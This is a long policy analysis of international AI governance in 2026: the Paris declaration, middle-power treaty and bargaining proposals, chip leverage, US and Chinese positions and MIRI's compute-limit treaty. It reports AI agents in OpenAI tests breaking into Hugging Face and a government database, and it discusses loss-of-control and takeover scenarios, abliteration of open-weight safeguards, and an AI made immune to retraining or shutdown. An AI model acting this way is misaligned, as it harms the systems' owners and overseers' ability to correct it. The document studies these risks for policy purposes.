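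How much these countries would lose from a slowdown is very uncertain. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News gives two estimates. The World Bank has said AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade if they fix their gaps in electricity, internet access and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next ten years under the right conditions. That is 0.4% a year, or roughly one extra year of ordinary growth by the end of the decade. If the World Bank is right, Shettima has good reason to be impatient. But both estimates depend on power lines and schools, which a pause in training frontier models wouldn't delay.

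### The Security Council and the Global Dialogue

On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The speakers included Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The Council therefore heard from both the company whose agents had carried out the July break-in and the company they had broken into.

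According to Aguirre, all three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These proposals closely match the Call's second request and overlap with its first. None of them requires a company to train its models more slowly. Companies would benefit most obviously from having a single set of tests instead of dozens of national ones, which would also suit small countries that can't run their own.

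To explain why AI belonged before the Council, whose job is to maintain peace, the French government argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in biology and chemistry as well as in hacking. In an example from the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. Australia was among the Call's first signatories.

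The Security Council can impose obligations on every member of the United Nations, which no declaration can do, and it is the only UN body that could bind the AI developers' home governments. But those governments, the United States and China, can each veto its decisions, and the US representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

Every state can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 along with the scientific panel. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It can't bind anyone, but it is a natural place to discuss the institution the Call proposes. The Congolese government supports both the Dialogue and a fund to build up countries' technical capacity.

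If each of the 193 members spoke for only five minutes, the speeches would take up the whole two-day meeting, about 16 hours. The ten months between meetings are a bigger problem, because Anthropic has already produced two new versions of Mythos since July. Governments that rely on the Dialogue to respond to new models would always be discussing old ones. An institution with permanent staff that could call a meeting at short notice would fix that, which is probably the best argument for the Call's third request.

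### The Paris declaration

Emmanuel Macron hosted the next attempt at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's Brad Smith, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Reports of who signed differ, and so do the official lists. On the day of the declaration, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed the same six states plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but not the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, OpenAI,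 Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the discussions, but the United States didn't sign. Stanciuc notes that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either, and Musk's xAI is on neither list. Two of the four leading American developers made no commitment. Only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call are on either list, and Germany, Kenya and South Africa are not among them. Sierra Leone is the only African state.

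The Paris declaration is longer than the Call and goes further in some places, mostly because companies were there to make their own promises.

| | The Call, September | The Paris declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release, by independent evaluators with enough access | A common framework; independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Training and use inside the company | Not covered | Developers must be able to shut models down |
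| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Companies and governments also share early warning signs |
| International institution | Members of the United Nations explore one | None; signatories may explore a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents |
| Access for other countries | The gap must not widen | AI should be "widely available to all" |
| Pause, limit or penalty | None | None |

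Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, as well as models that escape human control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. This could help a country like Sierra Leone more than anything else in the text, because an official there could compare the test results of several models before buying one, without employing anyone who can run the tests. The benefit depends heavily on who decides which findings are sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence showed that same month.

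Developers' own promise on outside testing is weaker. They will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could read that as permission to carry on as before. Anthropic committed to less in Paris than it had offered evaluators on its own in September.

The promise on shutdown is clearer. Developers promise to build ways to stop any model whose operation they control, "including during training and internal use". This closes the gap the Call left open, since the promise would have applied to the agents in OpenAI's July tests. OpenAI's new central cut-off system is one such mechanism.

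It has two limits. First, it doesn't reach downloaded copies of open-weight models, which several of the companies that signed, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release. The developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, which removes such a model's safeguards by finding and cancelling the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests. Second, only developers control the switch, and the Paris text gives no government the emergency cut-off that Mottley wanted. Governments do recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border harm. That would cover her hacked bank if the damage were large enough, but they set no date for changing any law.

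The signatories want rapid alerts about incidents, a common way of classifying them, and protected channels for whistleblowers. OpenAI acted quickly in July. It stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, connected them to the Hugging Face attack on the 20th and told the public on the 21st. A shared system would be more valuable when a developer is slower, or when agents enter systems in several countries and only one of them notices. Other governments could then learn what to look for from that country's report.

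The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both list verification among the areas in which the signatories want quick results. The word is missing from the Canadian text, though Ottawa may have posted an earlier draft. The difference has no practical effect so far, because no version describes how verification would work.

### Does the declaration lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it does. Stanciuc adds that there are no shared limits on risk. The text supports the criticism, since it contains no deadlines, penalties or body to check whether the companies keep their word. In Seoul in May 2024, companies had already promised to each set their own thresholds for unacceptable danger, and two and a half years later the Paris signatories still didn't agree on common ones. Within three weeks of signing, Amodei was asking for a US law that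 would allow dangerous models to be blocked, and Altman for common limits on capability, which suggests that neither thought the declaration was enough.

The best reply is that nobody can enforce a limit before there is an agreed way to measure it. The dispute over perplexity showed how much even two willing companies disagreed about measurement, and a common evaluation framework would settle part of that. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Having made that promise in public, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it embarrassing to refuse a standard written by the French or British government, though they might answer that the competent authority for an American company is in Washington.

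Google and Meta didn't sign even a text without penalties, so fewer companies would probably have signed a stricter one. A company can install a switch or report an accident, as the declaration asks, without losing its place in the race, which it might lose by delaying a model. The promises are therefore more likely to last, but they don't slow anyone down. The declaration could make the race somewhat safer at its present speed if governments follow it up. Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. CeSIA will have been right if the public collection of test results is still empty by then and no signatory has written a standard for the companies to meet.

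### Signatories in the race

Many governments that want more control over frontier AI are also trying to build more of it. On the day of the Paris meeting, Macron wrote that developing "our technologies" must also include anticipating and controlling their risks, but he did not suggest that France should stop developing them.

Norway, which launched the Call with Finland, has made AI arrangements with several partners. In the Norwegian Government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, ministers agreed to explore expanding computing capacity and working together on frontier models with safety as a basic design principle. Canada's later agreement with Finland uses much the same terms. Karianne Tung, Norway's digital minister, said in the Norwegian Government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026) that she wanted "robust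 options" in AI, including large language models. Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway agreed with Britain to cooperate on computing power, defence and AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the supply of chips and raw materials for AI, as described in the Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. A country of fewer than six million people can't expect to build everything alone, and having several partners protects it if one withdraws access.

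The largest plans came on 2 December. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland are joining the European Commission in a European Future AI Initiative, which will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a laboratory for "sovereign" AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands had signed the Call at its launch, and France two days later. The same day, the French presidency published a second "Paris call", for European technological and industrial leadership (Élysée, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders*, 2026).

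Eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, made their own pact in Paris that week to "win the AI race" together, and their projects might yield up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). That would be a little under 1% of the European Union's economic output. Mistral had signed the declaration on safety less than a month before. None of the promises in that declaration concerns speed, so a company can keep them and still try to win the race.

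These plans give the signatories a commercial interest in the rules they want. A fixed limit on capability would stop the leading American laboratories first and let a new European laboratory catch up, and American officials may suspect that this is its purpose. A limit can be a good idea even if it helps the people who propose it, but they will find it harder to persuade anyone who would lose by it.

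The European governments have an unusually good way to answer that suspicion. They can attach conditions to their own public computing capacity, even though they can't order OpenAI to admit independent evaluators. They could require the new laboratory to have outside testing from its first training run, publish the results and install a shutdown switch that a public authority can use. These conditions would go further than anything the companies accepted in Paris, and they wouldn't require consent from Washington or Beijing.

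## What countries outside the United States and China could do together

The leading developers had little to fear from rejecting the September Call or the Paris declaration. Middle powers might have more influence if they used what they control, such as chipmaking machines, computer memory and large markets. Some writers want these countries to push for a binding treaty to stop anyone, including the two superpowers, from building superintelligence. Others think they should bargain for access to the best AI and a secure place in the economy it creates.

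### The Vassal's Wager

The argument for a treaty begins with *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which forecasts what happens if countries make no agreement. It assumes that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. The country with the best AI then also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow, until it can dominate every other country. The superpowers foresee this and put the full resources of the state into the race.

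The race can end in three ways. One superpower may win and dominate the world permanently. A superpower that is falling behind may attack first, starting a major war. Or people may lose control of the AI, which could lead to human extinction. Rendall and colleagues also identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence, and write that a winner could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

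An attack is more likely if progress is predictable or each side can see the other's programme, because the country that is behind then knows when its last chance to attack has come. Openness can therefore be dangerous in a race without rules, even though an agreement to slow down would require it.

Middle powers have few ways to influence the race by themselves. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by cutting off supplies, but the paper predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the threat would be hard to believe because the country would have to decide whether a particular research project justified nuclear war, with no smaller step to try first.

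The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. The wager succeeds only if that superpower finishes first, avoids a major war, keeps control of its AI and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If a country put the chances of these at 50%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, the wager would have about a 22% chance of success. Raising the chance of finishing first to 70% would increase that only to 31%.

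A country that stays neutral faces the same risks of war and loss of control, so the wager may still be its best choice if it has to act alone. But a large enough group of countries acting together might reduce both risks.

The forecast depends heavily on the claim that a lead can only grow, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that theft or sabotage could end one. The paper's predictions are less confident if progress stops before AI can automate its own development. Even then, the paper predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic influence if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies. Either way, a country's bargaining position is probably stronger now than it will be later.

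### A treaty without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the follow-up, proposes a treaty that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Its rules for checking compliance borrow from a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That draft would halt dangerous advances but keep existing, safe AI in use. The follow-up concentrates on how to make other countries join.

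Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty. If a country kept pursuing dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would set out in advance the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one. All members would act together, so any country that retaliated would have to spread its retaliation across all of them.

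In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show each other that they were willing to join without provoking a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people, so they would need India or several large developing countries to start the treaty.

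As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. The hope behind the plan is that the superpowers would eventually see an advantage in joining, because whichever joined first would leave its rival isolated. But the first to join would also have to stop its own programme, so it would need to be confident that isolation would stop its rival's in time.

RAND's game shows why a trade penalty could deter a country from accelerating when fear of disaster doesn't. If its rival is already accelerating, the country faces the shared danger whatever it does, but it pays the penalty only if it accelerates too. In the earlier illustration, accelerating raised a country's expected winnings by 32, before counting the danger, so a penalty above 32 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. But if the prize for being first rose from 100 to 1,000, the penalty would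 have to exceed 392.

The plan itself acknowledges that even complete isolation might not be enough once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach. Alex Amadori, who co-wrote it, replied to a critic that harsh economic measures could at least slow the superpowers down while middle powers got "more serious with their military deterrence". He thinks this has a good chance of working.

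That chance looks small. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence after an armed attack, and a treaty among some countries can't change what the Charter permits against others. Striking a superpower's data centre could also start the war that the treaty is meant to prevent. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, accepts that restraint probably needs credible deterrence and that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force. But it argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. That argument is more convincing for economic sanctions than for an attack on a nuclear power.

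The import restrictions would also hurt members immediately. While the United States stayed out, their companies and hospitals could lose services they use every day. They could still run open-weight models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind. A government would have to explain to voters why it was giving up useful AI to prevent a danger that many of them consider remote.

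### Bargaining for access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, thinks middle powers should find work that AI companies can't do without. *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht's paper, calls these parts of the economy bottlenecks. They include the machines and memory needed for AI chips, as well as the work that turns AI's results into products. If AI designs a cancer drug, for example, someone still has to run the clinical trials and build a factory to make it. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this kind of work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly describes robotics and industrial AI as the best opportunity, although China is already strong in both.

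A country that runs trials or builds factories better than any other has some influence without threatening anybody, because AI companies want to do business with it. But it has to hold on to the businesses that do this work. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht urged governments to screen foreign purchases of such companies, since American investors may understand their future value before the host countries do. He also recommended modernising factories so that they work well with AI, because otherwise the United States would have a reason to build its own.

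Leicht suggests that governments offer AI companies data centres in return for a promise that their countries can buy any model the companies sell to Americans. He prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington because a dispute over trade or defence could easily wreck an agreement between governments. If Washington later tried to cut off a partner, the companies would lobby to protect their investment. But the US government could still stop a company from keeping its promise, as Anthropic found when it had to switch off Fable. Leicht therefore recommends in *Import Imperatives* that countries buy from several suppliers and keep less advanced models at home as a reserve.

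After the shutdown, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) described America's allies as "collateral damage" of a domestic decision. Leicht thinks they would be fully protected only if a group of allied democracies built its own frontier model. He estimates that this would take four years, $500 billion and about three million advanced chips, and that every six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion. He doubts that it will happen, because finance ministries would have to borrow for a project with no clear way of earning the money back. Even that budget may be too small, since it comes to $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what the largest American cloud companies were on course to invest in 2026.

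Tom Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, proposes a more confrontational plan in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* Because the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, he argues, they should give that help, build data centres, invest in the AI companies and insist on equal access to their models. They should also be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses, because he thinks that without that alternative they can only ask for favours.

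Access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, expertise and customers, most of which are outside the United States. Suppose AI produces $100 of extra value and its suppliers keep $20. If three-quarters of the rest goes to people outside the United States, they get $60. If a dominant supplier kept $70, they would get only $22.50. Middle powers therefore have a strong interest in competition between AI companies, even though competition makes it harder for those companies to slow down.

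Davidson's second stage is a safeguard in case the United States becomes too powerful to bargain with. US allies would ask it to build superintelligence that refuses to help attack or dominate them. For this to bind a future president, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres. Davidson admits that this could mean permanently handing military and political power to AI. Outsiders would also have to verify who would win if Americans later tried to take that power back, which is much harder than checking how a model was trained. He suggests that allies could demand, at an earlier point, the ability to disable American data centres if Washington broke its promise of access, though it is hard to imagine any US government agreeing to that.

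Bargaining would do less than the treaty to reduce the pressure to race. In the game models, a developer slows down if winning becomes less valuable, but selling access to allies lets the winner keep most of its prize. Bargaining also doesn't narrow the gap between the United States and China unless allies carry out their threat to supply China. That would make the race closer and leave the leader less time to spend on safety. Davidson thinks stronger middle powers might be able to push the superpowers to slow down, but he warns that more powerful countries could intensify competition and make war more likely.

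### Could the Netherlands withhold its machines?

The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest patterns on advanced chips. Developing them cost tens of billions of dollars, and nobody else is close to making a replacement. So if any middle power can put pressure on Washington, the Netherlands should be able to.

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, examines a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024, drawing on interviews with former senior officials from both countries. The United States wanted ASML to stop selling China its most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are older than EUV machines but can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and introduced controls that June. ASML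 kept shipping under licence for months, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. After Washington complained, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences in January 2024.

The interviews suggest that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay may not reflect Dutch influence. Washington could also have controlled exports of the machines without Dutch consent, under a rule that covers foreign products made with US technology. One official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The Americans held back from using it mostly because they valued their alliances. None of the former US officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

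The Dutch never threatened to cut off the United States, so the case doesn't show how Washington would react if they did. The likely costs can still be worked out from ASML's business.

| Step | Cost to the United States | Cost to the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| The Dutch stop new EUV deliveries | Chip production grows more slowly, but existing machines keep running | ASML loses major customers, and its suppliers lose work |
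| ASML withdraws its maintenance engineers | Existing production starts to suffer | Customers look for another supplier |
| Washington blocks American parts | New EUV machines become unavailable everywhere | ASML can't build EUV machines for anyone |
| Washington widens the dispute | Its alliances weaken | Trade, banking and military protection are at risk |

The main weakness in a Dutch threat to withhold ASML's machines is that they rely on American parts. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips that American AI developers need, so the Dutch would also have to cut off Taiwan, a middle power they might want as a partner. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union, so lost sales would quickly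 hurt other European countries too.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage over a stronger country only if that country can't easily replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and couldn't escalate until the middle power gave in. The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. The blogger guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, adds that cutting off supply would weaken this leverage. ASML sells to a few customers and improves its machines by working with them. If it cut one off, the others would have a strong reason to pay for alternatives. The Dutch government would also have to force a private company to damage its own business.

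A threat is believable only if the country making it would rather carry it out than give in. Suppose the Netherlands rates the harm from losing access to frontier AI at 10 and the harm from a full dispute with Washington at 50. American officials can safely ignore a Dutch threat, because giving in would hurt the Netherlands less. But if Dutch leaders came to believe that superintelligence in American hands would end their country's independence, and rated that loss at 100, the same threat would become believable.

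Amadori relies on something similar when he says the treaty needs deep agreement among middle powers about the dangers. He thinks a government would be hard to buy off if it expected even the best outcome of the race to leave it under permanent US control.

### Would a group do better?

guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, proposes that middle powers combine their strengths before spending $500 billion on a model. The Netherlands would bring lithography, South Korea memory, Japan chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. If the group held together, it might get access without building anything. If it fell apart, its members would have learned cheaply that the larger project would probably have failed too.

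Seven allies acting together would add less pressure on the United States than their number suggests. An advanced AI chip needs both Dutch lithography and fast memory, so an American company that has lost one gains little from still having the other. Acting together would mainly protect the country that carries out the threat to cut off supplies. Washington would find it harder to punish seven important allies than one, and the other six could compensate the Netherlands for its losses.

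The United States could respond by offering each ally a separate deal. The first to accept would be treated favourably, while those that stayed in the treaty would face more of the retaliation. Amadori suggests very heavy penalties for leaving the treaty but admits that its first version doesn't include them. Paying members to stay might work better than threatening them, since they would already face threats from the United States.

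Military dependence makes the problem worse, because many of the countries with the best leverage rely on US protection. South Korea and Japan depend on it against their neighbours, as Taiwan does against China, and European governments need American intelligence to help Ukraine. Washington could make them reconsider without mentioning AI. Middle powers could reduce this dependence by spending more on their own defence, but that would take years, and the treaty proposal describes timing as critical.

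### What these countries have put into law

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, written for the NUS Asia Research Institute, Alex Capri argues that middle powers now have to build international safety rules because the superpowers won't. The middle powers' own laws give some idea of how ready they are.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied 19 countries and territories and the European Union, none of which had a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. They looked for assessment of large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions with ways to detect violations, and reporting of serious incidents. Outside experts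 checked the results for each place. The team also recorded where a full search had found nothing, so that readers can tell a missing rule from an incomplete search.

The study covers 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing, 90 rely on self-assessment and six are in binding law. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the European Union and one in South Korea, although the study's abstract says no such duty exists outside the European Union.

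Half of the jurisdictions had no requirement of their own that serious incidents be reported. Eleven had a body that evaluates AI, but only the European Union had given that body the power to act on its findings.

The results are especially discouraging for the proposed treaty, which needs clear red lines. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how someone uses AI and only 24 concern what a model can do. None specifies the level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive hacking. More than half don't specify who would detect a violation. A coalition would have to write most of its rules from scratch.

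The study counts what is in written texts, and practice can be stricter. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", though Japan has no binding law of this kind. The study also leaves out military AI, and its 20 jurisdictions weren't chosen to be representative. It's hard to blame Washington for all of the gaps. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April and had no relevant rules at the end of July, yet in September it signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for mandatory testing. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fix many of these weaknesses at home without waiting for an international agreement.

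### Different fears and unequal bargaining power

Members of a coalition against superintelligence would need to fear roughly the same thing. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that when middle powers and emerging economies discuss AI sovereignty, they worry mainly about dependence and foreign control. Catastrophic risks often seem remote to them. The American order that shut down Fable strengthened these worries, though it also drew attention to what such models can do. A government that fears being cut off will probably prefer a good import deal to a treaty that restricts imports.

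Several countries also benefit from keeping their options open. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues and mediate between them. The United Arab Emirates has gone further. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), it used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and gained access to advanced models. It would risk a great deal by joining a bloc against Washington. Each successful private deal like this makes a common front less likely. The G7's "trusted partners" scheme would have had a similar effect by rewarding countries for staying close to the United States.

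Poor countries have fewer options. Davidson says he mainly has in mind Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all have something that AI companies need. Kenya, for example, has no lithography machines to trade for access. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that even middle-income countries, including many in Latin America, could get stuck in lower-value roles such as hosting data centres. If the bargaining strategy works, the number of countries with good access may rise from two to perhaps twenty or thirty, while the rest fall further behind.

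The treaty could also hurt poor countries, since its trade restrictions apply to everyone outside it. A superpower could manage without trade with the coalition for some time, but a small importer might quickly run short of computing equipment. The pressure to join would therefore be greatest on countries that have no chance of building superintelligence. Members could avoid much of this harm by exempting countries with no large AI projects, as long as they checked that a superpower wasn't using those countries to get chips.

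The population requirement gives populous poorer countries influence over the treaty. Rich middle powers couldn't start it without them, so India, Nigeria or Indonesia could ask for electricity, training and guaranteed access to safe AI before signing. Barbados has too few people to make much difference to the total, so it would need a larger country to insist that the same terms apply to every member.

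## An agreement led by the United States and China

The United States and China could restrain their own developers if they agreed to, whereas middle powers would need years of hard bargaining to restrain the two countries. Neither government is close to signing such an agreement, but in November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the most detailed draft of one.

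### What Washington offers

Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Earlier that month he had told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the game models' terms, he thinks the prize for coming first is enormous. Many American voters would prefer a slower pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

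A week after the speech, Trump signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and outside audits and supervision by each company's board. It also says the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

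The White House Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews will follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

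The Accord removes one small reason to cut corners, because all six companies have promised to pay for audits and none falls behind the others by doing so. But an audit doesn't limit how fast a company trains its next model. Google and Meta signed the Accord but didn't join the Paris declaration six weeks later, which shows how much more influence the US government has over developers than other governments do.

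Smaller states get little from the Accord directly. If an auditor finds a fault and the company repairs it, users in Nairobi benefit as much as users in New York, but foreign governments aren't parties to the Accord and have no right to the findings. Washington's main offer to them is commercial. Since July 2025 it has promoted exports of American chips, models and software as a package. This could spread AI quickly, but buyers would depend on a government whose order cut off Anthropic's newest models in June. At the General Assembly, Emmanuel Macron argued that every region should have its own computing power and be able to audit the models it uses, though he also said France intends to take part in the race.

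### What Beijing offers

China's government is friendlier towards international rules, at least in its public statements. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for a greater voice for developing countries and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly, with American support, adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. A year later the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

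Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice-premier, said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. His analogy supports investing in safety, but it still assumes that AI development will accelerate. None of these statements included an offer to limit how capable Chinese models become, and China signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian Call nor the Paris declaration.

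The Chinese offer is in some ways more useful to a poor country than the American one. It includes training, a place in a new organisation and open-weight models from Chinese companies that the country can run itself. The offer also costs China little and wins its companies customers. Neither superpower has offered smaller states any control over its own developers.

The United States and China have agreed on one limit, saying in 2024 that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check that the other is complying. A halt to frontier AI would be far harder to agree on, because both would have to give up something they want and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

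### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. They therefore propose stopping progress towards it, possibly for decades, while keeping existing AI in use. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years, so the two superpowers would need most other countries to join.

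The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training for a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

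Several well-known models have already exceeded the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that worried OpenAI in early 2025, used about four times that amount. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because a given amount of computation produces better models every year. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Outsiders can also estimate computation from the number of chips, which makes this limit easier to check than the perplexity limit that OpenAI proposed.

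The draft would also give members 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it to a declared site if necessary, and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

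Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Normally, members could buy chips from each other, and countries outside the treaty could not buy any. China could therefore expect to get American chips again, under supervision, after years of export controls. That may be the draft's strongest attraction for Beijing and one of the hardest parts for Washington to accept.

Better methods could replace some of the missing computation, so the treaty would restrict research too. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. The treaty would ban some of this work and require monitoring of the rest. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars.

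An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training plans and propose new limits. Its head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

### From suspicion to response

If an engineer in a member country reported that a company there was secretly training a model on 2,000 unregistered H100s, the draft would protect the engineer from retaliation and oblige members to offer asylum. Such reports would matter a great deal at this scale. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure whether agencies can find sites with 1,000.

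Another member could raise the matter with the government concerned, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the evidence was strong, the member could skip this stage and ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States and China would both have to approve the inspection. The host government would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

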